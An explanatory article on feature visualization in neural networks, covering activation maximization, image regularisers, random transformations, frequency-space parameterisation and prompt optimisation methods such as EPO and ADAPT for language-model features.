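# Improving feature visualization by changing how the images are generated, and the limits of doing so

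## What is feature visualization, and which part of it do these methods change?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying a trained neural network by synthesising an input, usually an image, that a chosen part of the network responds to strongly. People can then look at the image to get an idea of what that part responds to. For example, a researcher might choose the "banana" output of a network that classifies photographs, start from random noise, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the pixels to make that output as high as possible. The technique dates from 2009, and most work on it since then has addressed the problem that the images tend to be hard to interpret.

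### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a score for each category in a fixed list. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue, and computes the scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and a neuron is the part of the layer that produces one activation.

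*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a fairly typical classifier of the period. It begins with five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern is present at each position. The first layer has 64 channels and the next four have 256 each. The convolutional layers are followed by fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from all the activations of the previous layer. The network outputs a score for each of 1,000 classes.

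Training means finding weights that produce the correct scores. Simonyan and colleagues used 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient of the error, which is how much the error would grow or shrink if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats with more photographs.

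Nobody specifies what the neurons between a network's input and output should respond to. In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described what they usually come to respond to in networks of 10 to 30 layers. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to things as complex as whole buildings. This general tendency doesn't tell us what a particular neuron or channel does. Feature visualization is one way to find out. The part being studied is called a *unit*, which can be a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons).

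### Activation maximization

The usual way to make the image is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced and named. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes image $x$. The aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the image with the highest activation, while the weights stay frozen at the values that training gave them. For a deep network there is no formula that delivers $x^*$ directly, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent, in many small steps:

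$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

In each step, the network processes the current image to produce the unit's activation. Backpropagation then gives a derivative for each number in the image, which measures how much the activation would change if that number rose slightly. Each number changes by its derivative times the step size $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.05, a pixel's red value of 0.50 with a derivative of 0.2 rises to 0.51, and a neighbouring value of 0.50 with a derivative of −0.4 drops to 0.48. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and each step updates them all at once. The next step starts from the altered image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image in *Feature Visualization* (2017), whose recipe many later studies reuse. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used 8,192 in *Class Visualizations and Activation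 Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, with a network that classifies tissue from microscope slides.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that feature visualization is nearly the same computation as training, except that it changes the input image and keeps the network's weights fixed, instead of changing the weights using a fixed set of photographs.

The bare formula needs some limit on $x$. The summed input to a first-layer neuron is a linear function of the image, so doubling the contrast doubles that input, and without a limit the "best" image would have enormous pixel values. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after every step to the average size (norm) of the training examples. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty, maximising $f(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$. Such a constraint or penalty is called a regulariser. These two keep the pixel values in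 range but do not keep fine-grained noise out of the image, and much of the later literature is about stronger regularisers. Regularisers are part of the generation process, which here means everything that turns a fixed network and a chosen unit into an image, including the objective, the starting point and the form in which the optimiser stores the picture.

### Choosing what to maximise

"The activation of the chosen unit" can mean several things, and the choice changes the image. *Feature Visualization* has a list of the common objectives:

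| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation, at one position in one channel | The pattern that excites the neuron at that position |
| Channel | The activations of one channel at all positions | The pattern that excites its filter anywhere in the image |
| Whole layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer already responds to in the starting image |
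| Class score | The output for one class before softmax | The evidence for that class |
| Class probability | The output for one class after softmax | That class relative to all the others |

Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. For visualizing a whole class, the choice is between the last two rows. Softmax is the formula that turns the raw scores $S_c$ (also called logits) into probabilities that add up to one:

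$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Most researchers maximise a class's raw score rather than its probability. The standard reason, from Simonyan and colleagues, is that a class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall. In a network with two classes, if the target has a score of 2 and the other class a score of 1, the target's probability is 73%. If the other score falls to −3, the probability rises to 99%, although the target's score is unchanged. An image made by maximising the probability may therefore show little more than the absence of other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent".

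Olah and colleagues also got better images from raw scores, but they were less sure why, and suggested that softmax may just be hard to optimise through. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give this some support in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The gradient of the target's probability, $p_c$, contains $p_c$ as a multiplier. On a noise image, a network with 1,000 classes may well assign the target a probability near one in a thousand, which shrinks the gradient by the same factor. Maximising $\log p_c$ removes the multiplier, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and saw no gain over plain probabilities. The two reports may be compatible, because the successful work that Nguyen and colleagues cite also used a learned model of natural images, and *Feature Visualization* notes that very strong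 regularisation of that sort fixes the trouble with probabilities anyway.

An image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the score for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is particular to either class. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, had the same problem with a network that predicts activity in different regions of the human brain. Images that maximised one region's predicted response tended to raise the predicted responses of many other regions too, so Bladon and Bent subtracted the mean prediction for the rest of the cortex. The raw score is still the default for ordinary class images, and Gustav and colleagues found that it gave the most coherent and recognisable results on their tissue classifier.

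### Why synthesise an image at all

A much simpler way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These dataset examples are real images, and they can show a variety of things the unit responds to.

A photograph that activates a unit also contains things that did not cause the activation. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, and the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Eight more pictures will not show it either if birds in the collection nearly always sit on branches. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation does better here because it separates what causes an activation from what merely correlates with the cause. An optimised image starts as noise, so any structure it ends up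 with is there because it raised the activation or because a regulariser favoured it, not because it happened to be next to the object in a photograph.

The best-known illustration is in *Inceptionism*, where the images Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised for "dumbbell" included a muscular arm. They guessed that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Looking through those photographs would have revealed the arms, but not that arm-like pixels raise the dumbbell score. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in a network that writes captions. Images optimised for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches but no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still produced a caption that included a bird.

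Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) support the complaint about dataset examples in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They studied vision transformers, a newer type of network in which every patch of the image can influence every other, and found that the patches where a feature is most active are often not the patches that make it active. They found the responsible patches without synthesizing images, by tracing the activation back to them, and checked the result by inserting those patches and measuring the feature's response. So it seems that looking at photographs cannot separate causes from correlates, but experimenting on them can, whether by inserting patches or by editing out the bird.

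The argument for optimisation also depends on the strength of the regularisation. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum. At the strongly regularised end, a learned model of natural images shapes the result and can reintroduce misleading correlations. For example, it could add a branch because branches often appear with birds. With little regularisation, a high activation may be caused by something the network never encounters in use. Bladon and Bent's optimised image for the brain's face area contained recognisable facial features, but its predicted response was about four times that of a portrait photograph, so by that measure it was far from a typical face.

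### From 2009 to the present

Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started the ascent from nine random images per unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a full-scale ImageNet classifier, as far as they knew for the first time. Two years later, Mordvintsev and colleagues also required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They applied the whole-layer objective to ordinary photographs too, and the resulting pictures, with dogs and pagodas appearing in clouds and horizons, became popular online as DeepDream. In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined the existing techniques, visualized every channel of a classifier called GoogLeNet,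 and released their code.

The technique is still in use, often on networks developed after 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the same objective and update rule to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and got more diffuse images from the transformer than from the convolutional networks. *SALVE* (2025) extends activation maximization to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

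In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) added a layer to a standard classifier so that it predicted brain activity, then used it to synthesise images for five brain regions. They showed the images to two volunteers in a scanner. In both volunteers, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one volunteer and in only one region for the other, so the evidence is encouraging but comes from a very small sample.

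Synthesised images remain hard to read. When Gustav and colleagues had four pathologists label tissue images, the pathologists' agreement was 0.75 on real scans and 0.31 on synthesised class images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants a clearer image can change how the image is generated, how the network is trained, or what data it is trained on. One change to the training method is to train on inputs perturbed to mislead the network, which makes it less sensitive to small perturbations. Changing the training method or data produces images of a different network, which is a drawback if people are using the original. Changing only the generation process avoids this because it leaves the network as it is.

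Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, observe that most research changes how the images are generated, regardless of how the network was trained, and that very little changes the training data. Their own work is an exception, because they trained networks on photographs with the backgrounds removed. They make the observation in a short review of earlier work and support it with two references rather than a count, but earlier and later work fits it. *Feature Visualization* has a timeline of ten works from 2009 to 2016, all of which concern how to make or find the image rather than how to train the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes another way of generating the image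 as the remedy.

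## Why does plain optimisation give noise, and how do penalties and random transformations reduce it?

Gradient ascent on an image's pixels, with no constraint except a limit on the pixel values, usually produces dense, fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The image activates the output strongly, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but nobody would recognise one in it. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size doesn't help. A long enough run tends to reveal some of what the unit detects, but noise still dominates the image.

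The noise is high-frequency, meaning that values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are gradual changes like the shading on a wall. There are two main explanations for why optimisation produces so much noise, and they have different implications for removing it.

### Uneven gradients

Some of the noise may come from the way a classifier shrinks the image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution moves the filter by more than one pixel at a time, and pooling replaces each small block of activations with its maximum or average. *Feature Visualization* points out that both operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. It describes this as an important part of the cause, but says that nobody fully understands the noise.

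A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3 along a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two positions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from every position that covers a pixel, so if the contributions are equal, pixel 3 gets twice the gradient of pixel 4. In two dimensions a pixel can fall under one, two or four positions, and gradient ascent produces a matching grid pattern in the image. Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, because only the largest activation in each block affects the output and the others get a gradient of zero. A deep network has several such layers, each with its own grid.

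The gradient is accurate, since a pixel under four filter positions has more influence than its neighbour. But the grid comes from the network's architecture and would be there even if the weights were random, so it isn't evidence of what the unit has learned to detect.

### Sensitivity to patterns that people cannot see

The other explanation is that trained networks respond to faint, fine-grained patterns that people don't notice. The main evidence is adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to care about but enough to make a network give the wrong label. In one from Nguyen and colleagues, a network labels a slightly altered picture of a school bus "ostrich". The procedure for making such an image is almost the same as activation maximization, except that it starts from a photograph instead of noise.

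Zhu and Cangelosi blame the noise mainly on this sensitivity. They argue that the gradient often has large high-frequency components, and that networks can classify well using textures, colour statistics and high-frequency details that people wouldn't recognise. In a footnote to *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) similarly suggest that visualizations of standard vision models are often hard to parse, despite significant research, "possibly" because the models rely on features that are unintelligible to people. They cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who call these non-robust features, meaning patterns that help a network to classify but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. For their main figures, Wong and colleagues used adversarially trained models, whose features tend to be closer to what people see. The footnote's explanation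 is a conjecture, but it shows that experienced researchers still had trouble with the noise in 2021, when all the penalties described below were already available.

The cause of the noise determines what is lost by removing it. If the noise comes from uneven gradients, it is a fault of the search, and removing it loses nothing of interest. If it comes from the network's sensitivity, it is a property of the model, and removing it makes the picture clearer by hiding something the network uses. Both explanations could be true. Measured activations show that the network responds to noise images, but it is much less clear whether similar noise plays a part when the network processes ordinary photographs.

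### Why faint noise can match a visible pattern

A simple calculation shows how noise can compete with a visible pattern even without strides or pooling. Take a unit whose activation is just a weighted sum of the values in the image:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose the image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values and every weight has a size of 0.01. The weights are all positive in one square of 32 by 32 pixels and have random signs everywhere else. A person would hope to see that square appear bright in the visualization.

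Start from a uniform grey image and change every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The activation rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

Now start again and brighten only the square, by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the activation rises by

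$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 \approx 6.1$$

An invisible change can therefore raise the activation nearly as much as an obvious one, because it adds up over so many values. Gradient ascent also produces the faint change from the first step. The gradient of this unit is its list of weights, which all have the same size, so each step moves every value in the image by the same amount. After 50 steps of 1/255, the noise has reached a strength of 0.2 and the activation has risen by about 295. The square has also appeared, but only as a small flat area in an image full of noise. Similarly, *Feature Visualization* reports that long runs bring out some of what a unit detects but bury it in noise.

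A real network isn't linear, but a linear approximation is usually good enough for very small changes. The example also assumes that the signs of the weights are random. If neighbouring weights mostly had the same sign, the faint change would be smooth. So the number of pixels explains why tiny changes can have a large total effect, but the jagged appearance must come from the network's architecture or from what it has learned.

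### Penalties on the image

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( f(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

The regulariser $R(x)$ should be large for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each step moves the image up the gradient of $f$ and down the gradient of $R$. The choice of $R$ depends on what one thinks is unnatural about the noise.

**L2 penalty.** Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of squares, $R(x) = \sum_i x_i^2$. In the example above, with grey stored as zero, the faint noise has a sum of squares of about 2.3, and the bright square has one of about 123. The two changes raise the activation by almost the same amount, but the penalty on the square is over 50 times larger. For a given activation, an L2 penalty therefore favours faint noise spread across the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues also list a more general version,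 the $\alpha$-norm, which can penalise extreme values more heavily, but it has the same weakness because it doesn't compare neighbouring pixels either.

**Total variation.** This penalty adds up the differences between each value and its neighbours. In the form that *SALVE* uses, it is

$$TV(x) = \sum \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

where $v$ is the difference between a value and the one directly below it, $h$ is the difference between that value and the one to its right, and the sum runs over every pixel in each of the three colours.

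Applied to the example, the formula gives about 980 for the faint noise and about 76 for the bright square, where only the border contributes. Total variation therefore penalises the noise more than the square, as a person would want. However, every edge adds to the penalty in proportion to its length and contrast. A single outline adds little, but fur, feathers and grass consist almost entirely of small edges. If a unit does respond to fur, the penalty discourages the texture that the image should show.

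**Blurring.** Instead of calculating a penalty, one can blur the image slightly at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $r$ is a blur, such as a Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values. Nguyen and colleagues note that this form is more flexible than a penalty, because $r$ can be any operation on the image, including one without a derivative. In the example, replacing each value with the average of its 3-by-3 block reduces the noise's contribution from 5.9 to about 0.8. The square's contribution falls only from 6.1 to 5.9, because most of its pixels have neighbours with the same value.

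Blurring also removes real edges. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller for higher frequencies. If the gradient adds the same amount $p$ to a wave at every step, the wave's strength settles at $p/(1-g)$. A low-frequency wave with $g = 0.99$ can build up to $100p$, but a high-frequency wave with $g = 0.5$ never exceeds $2p$. *Feature Visualization* describes this effect as an L2 penalty with a separate weight for each frequency. Sharp edges need high-frequency waves, and the blur weakens these by the same factor whether they belong to the outline of a dog or to noise.

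**Bilateral filtering.** A bilateral filter is a blur that mostly averages over neighbours with similar values:

$$r(x)_i = \frac{\sum_j k_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j k_{ij}}, \qquad k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_d^2} - \frac{(x_i - x_j)^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)$$

The distance between pixels $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and the two $\sigma$ settings control how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in value. If $\sigma_v$ is 0.1, a neighbour that differs by 0.02 gets almost full weight, and one that differs by 0.5 gets almost none. Pixels on opposite sides of a strong edge therefore don't mix, and the edge stays sharp. *Feature Visualization* calls this a slight improvement on ordinary blurring. The filter removes noise while it is still faint, but once a speck differs from its neighbours by much more than $\sigma_v$, the filter preserves it as it would an edge.

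**Gradient blurring.** One can also blur the gradient and leave the image alone:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, G\!\left(\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

where $G$ is the blur. The difference from blurring the image is larger than it looks. Nothing now wears away what is already in the picture, so a fast wave with $g = 0.5$ grows by $0.5p$ at every step and reaches $500p$ after 1,000 steps, when blurring the image would have held it at $2p$. High frequencies develop more slowly, but they do develop if the gradient consistently pushes for them. *Feature Visualization* therefore doubts whether this is a regulariser at all. It treats gradient blurring as preconditioning, which means optimising the same objective in other coordinates, and optimising an image's frequencies directly is a development of the same idea.

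These methods all act on the relation between a pixel and its surroundings, as do methods that match the colours of small patches to those of real photographs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they make the images much more interpretable but only bring the local statistics closer to those of natural images. Penalised images for "bell pepper" still tend to show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which is enough to pick out peppers among 1,000 classes. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another piece of skin is easier with pixel-by-pixel optimisation than arranging the pieces properly. We can't tell which from the images alone. Researchers have tried concentrating the changes near the centre of the image and painting it gradually at increasing sizes. Nguyen and colleagues report that such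 techniques helped somewhat but added more settings to tune by hand.

### Random transformations

Transformation robustness takes a different approach. It doesn't penalise any property of the image, but asks that the image should still activate the unit after a small random shift, rotation or change of scale. The objective becomes an expected activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ f(\tau(x)) \big]$$

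where $\tau$ is a transformation drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{T}$. Calculating the full average at every step would be slow, so the usual procedure draws a single transformation, applies it, and passes the gradient back through it to the original image. Over many small steps the draws average out. Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, draw a new transformation at each of 1,000 steps.

The linear unit shows that this works because noise has to fit the weights almost pixel by pixel, while a larger shape doesn't. If the whole image moves sideways by one pixel, the faint noise no longer lines up with the random signs of the weights, and its contribution drops from 5.9 to about 0.1. The bright square loses one column out of 32 and still contributes about 6.0. Even after a shift of 16 pixels, it keeps half its effect.

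Random shifts, or jitter, probably also help with uneven gradients. A pixel that lies under four positions of a filter in one step may lie under only one in the next, so the checkerboards largely cancel out over many steps. Jitter would therefore reduce the noise under either explanation, so we can't use its success to decide which one is right.

*Feature Visualization* reports that even a small amount of transformation is very effective, especially in combination with a more general method for reducing high frequencies. Its 2,560-step recipe uses a learning rate of 0.05 and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each step according to recent gradients. What it adjusts is not the pixels themselves but the image's frequencies, with the colour channels decorrelated. At every step, it applies these transformations in order:

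1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

These changes make little difference to a person looking at a photograph, but they are large relative to fine-grained noise. In an image 224 pixels wide, a rotation of 5 degrees moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 10 pixels, and a rescaling of 5% moves it by nearly 6, so a pattern that repeats every few pixels cannot stay aligned.

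The method assumes that the unit responds similarly after such changes. This is reasonable for a class output, because a dog shifted by 16 pixels is still a dog. It is more doubtful for a neuron at a single position in an early layer, which receives input from only a small window of the image. A large shift moves the pattern out of that window, so the image with the highest average activation is likely to repeat the pattern around the window, and a viewer could mistake the repetition for part of what the neuron detects. This matters less for whole channels, which *Feature Visualization* mostly maximises. *Feature Visualization* shows the benefit of the transformations by visually comparing images made with and without them, but it doesn't measure whether people understand the unit better.

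The recipe is still in use, with small changes. *SALVE* applies it to a sparse autoencoder that takes in the 512 values which ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, calculates just before its final layer. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the activation of the autoencoder's feature $l$, the objective is

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2} \lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\, TV(x)$$

Each step pads the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifts it by 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it at random, and crops the centre back to 224 by 224. The gradient passes from the feature through the autoencoder and the classifier to the pixels. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image started as random noise, then showed vague round shapes, and finally showed objects with the texture of a golf ball.

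This is a good result for two penalties and a few transformations, but the test was easy. The classifier distinguishes only ten classes, and *SALVE* chose the feature because it was the most active one on photographs of golf balls, so the researcher already had good reason to expect what the image showed. A feature whose meaning nobody knew in advance would have been a harder test.

### The same idea for text

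Activation maximization for text needs a different regulariser and a different search method. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Plain gradient ascent is impossible because it changes the input in small steps, and no token lies partway between "dog" and "cat". *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that some earlier attempts optimised the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model and then replaced them with the nearest real tokens, but this replacement could destroy much of the activation.

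Thompson and colleagues started instead from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make chatbots produce objectionable content. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest changes. Backpropagation estimates how much placing each vocabulary token at each position in the prompt would raise the activation. The algorithm then creates a batch of variants, each with one random swap drawn from the most promising tokens, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best.

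Optimising a prompt with no further constraint produces gibberish. Checkerboards in the gradient can't be the reason, because language models of this kind don't have strided convolutions or pooling. Thompson and colleagues give the simpler explanation that fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible prompts and nothing keeps the optimiser within that part. The same is true of natural images among all possible images.

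The text equivalent of smoothness is fluency, and the language model itself can measure it. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, the cross-entropy is

$$H(t) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Ordinary text has a low cross-entropy and gibberish a high one. The objective, $f(t) - \lambda H(t)$, has the same form as for images. Because the best $\lambda$ varies a lot from unit to unit, Thompson and colleagues' algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works with eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once. It returns a range of prompts from fluent to highly activating, and a researcher can choose among them afterwards.

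They tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model, with prompts of 12 tokens. In one experiment they searched for prompts that would make the model predict "dog" without containing the word. A prompt ending in "can quickly startle your" made "dog" the most likely next token, with a raw score 0.97 above the second most likely token's. The largest lead, 4.62, came from a prompt that began with "canine" and continued in meaningless fragments. Its perplexity under the model, $e^{H(t)}$, was about 18,840, compared with about 91 for the fluent prompt.

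The most informative case is a neuron in the tenth layer that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO's prompts showed that it also responds to "exmaple", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and especially strongly to combinations such as "ie example, if". These combinations would be very hard to find in real text, and they suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several separate phrases. EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of real text, at similar fluency. But at activations below 5 the neuron also responds to many unrelated things, which the maximising prompts don't show. For another neuron, in the third layer, EPO again produced a higher activation than the dataset's best example, but Thompson and colleagues still couldn't work out what the neuron was for.

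They also compared EPO with a search of 100 million tokens of real text, using 350 random directions in the model's activations. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached clearly higher values. When they only allowed prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about the upper end for real text of that length, the dataset search did slightly better, so EPO's advantage on these directions came from text that hardly anyone would write.

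EPO often gets stuck, which is part of the problem. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone makes the prompt worse, so a search that swaps one token at a time may never find it. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by occasionally changing many tokens together. One of their variants has GPT-4o rewrite EPO's current prompts every 50 steps. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model fill in most of the rest.

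On 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, standard EPO achieved higher activations than the best dataset examples for 95% of features, and higher than prompts written by GPT-4o for 97%. The variant that fills in tokens beat standard EPO for 60%. These comparisons only count prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so the upper limit seems very loose compared with the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used, although the models and prompt lengths differ. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed closely with people's ratings of fluency, with a correlation of 0.94 on a subset of examples, but they warn that generic sentences and repeated words also score well.

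Some of the optimised prompts corrected a wrong impression of a feature. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded mostly to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts activated it more strongly by naming famous people from the past. An automatic description of another feature misled GPT-4o, but the optimised prompts showed that the feature mostly responds to the number "1".

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, questioned whether the fluency penalty is useful. They tested GCG with four strengths of the penalty on 50 features, with an emphasis on ones that were difficult for GCG. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set. Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5 for how clearly they showed the feature's pattern. A penalty of strength 1.0 made no significant difference to the ratings. Activation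 predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain GCG. Prompts that activated a feature more than any dataset example did were overwhelmingly interpretable, even when they weren't fluent.

This differs from images, where unconstrained optimisation produces high activations but nothing recognisable. A likely reason is that text can't be changed by amounts too small to notice. An image has 150,528 values that can each change slightly, while a ten-token prompt has only ten positions, and a feature for magnets probably won't become very active unless one of the ten tokens has something to do with magnets. Much of the gibberish in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments therefore seems to come from searches that got stuck before finding the right token, rather than from features that respond strongly to gibberish.

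Their own method, ADAPT, therefore focuses on the search. It builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, develops three groups of prompts separately so that they don't all converge on the same text, and alternates between using the gradient and using the model's predictions to find candidate token swaps. On 486 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG for 70% and higher than EPO for 79%, and its prompts also got significantly better ratings.

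Plain GCG beat EPO for 63% of features in the same comparison, whereas Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG for 92%. The difference is probably due to the scoring. Graham and colleagues excluded prompts outside their fluency limits, which removed most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and let GCG keep the best of six independent attempts. ADAPT still applies a fluency penalty, which grows stronger in later steps, but much of its preference for natural text comes from how it chooses candidates rather than from the objective, because tokens to which the model assigns high probability tend to form ordinary text.

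## Why optimise an image's frequencies instead of its pixels?

Blurring the gradient makes fine detail grow more slowly. We can get this effect more directly by having the optimiser adjust the frequencies that make up the image and setting how fast each one changes. *Feature Visualization* based its 2017 recipe on this idea. The recipe works well on networks from that period but badly on many later ones.

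### Magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a regular pattern of light and dark stripes, with a direction and a frequency, which is the number of times the pattern repeats across the image. The inverse transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, adds the waves up again and returns the original pixels. For each wave, the transform gives one complex number:

$$z = a + bi = r e^{i\varphi}$$

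The magnitude $r$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its light stripes fall. In a row of $N$ pixels, a wave of frequency $k$ adds an amount proportional to $r\cos(2\pi k n/N + \varphi)$ to pixel $n$. Changing the phase by $\pi$ swaps the light and dark stripes without changing $r$.

Shapes depend heavily on phase. Suppose a row of pixels contains 100 waves of different frequencies, each with a magnitude of 1. If they all peak at the same pixel, they add up to 100 there and largely cancel elsewhere, which makes a sharp bright line. If their phases are random, the sum is typically around $\sqrt{100/2} \approx 7$ above or below zero all along the row, which looks like noise. The two rows differ only in their phases. As Yıldırım recounts in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026), Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one photograph with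 the phases of another in 1981, and the result looked like the photograph that supplied the phases.

### Giving each frequency its own speed

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* writes the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $w$ contains a fixed weight for each frequency and $\odot$ multiplies each entry of $z$ by its weight. The optimiser adjusts $z$, and the weights are larger for low frequencies.

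To see the effect, look at a single wave. Its coefficient in the image is $c = wz$. If $g$ is the derivative of the activation with respect to $c$, the chain rule gives $wg$ as the derivative with respect to $z$. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes $z$ by $\eta w g$, and the image's coefficient changes by $w$ times that amount:

$$\Delta c = \eta\, w^2 g$$

Let the weight be one divided by the frequency, so a wave of frequency 1 has a weight of 1 and a wave of frequency 10 has a weight of 0.1. If both have the same $g$, the first grows 100 times as fast as the second. With Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, both values of $z$ change by about $\eta$ per step. The weight then scales each wave's growth once instead of twice, so the first wave grows roughly 10 times as fast.

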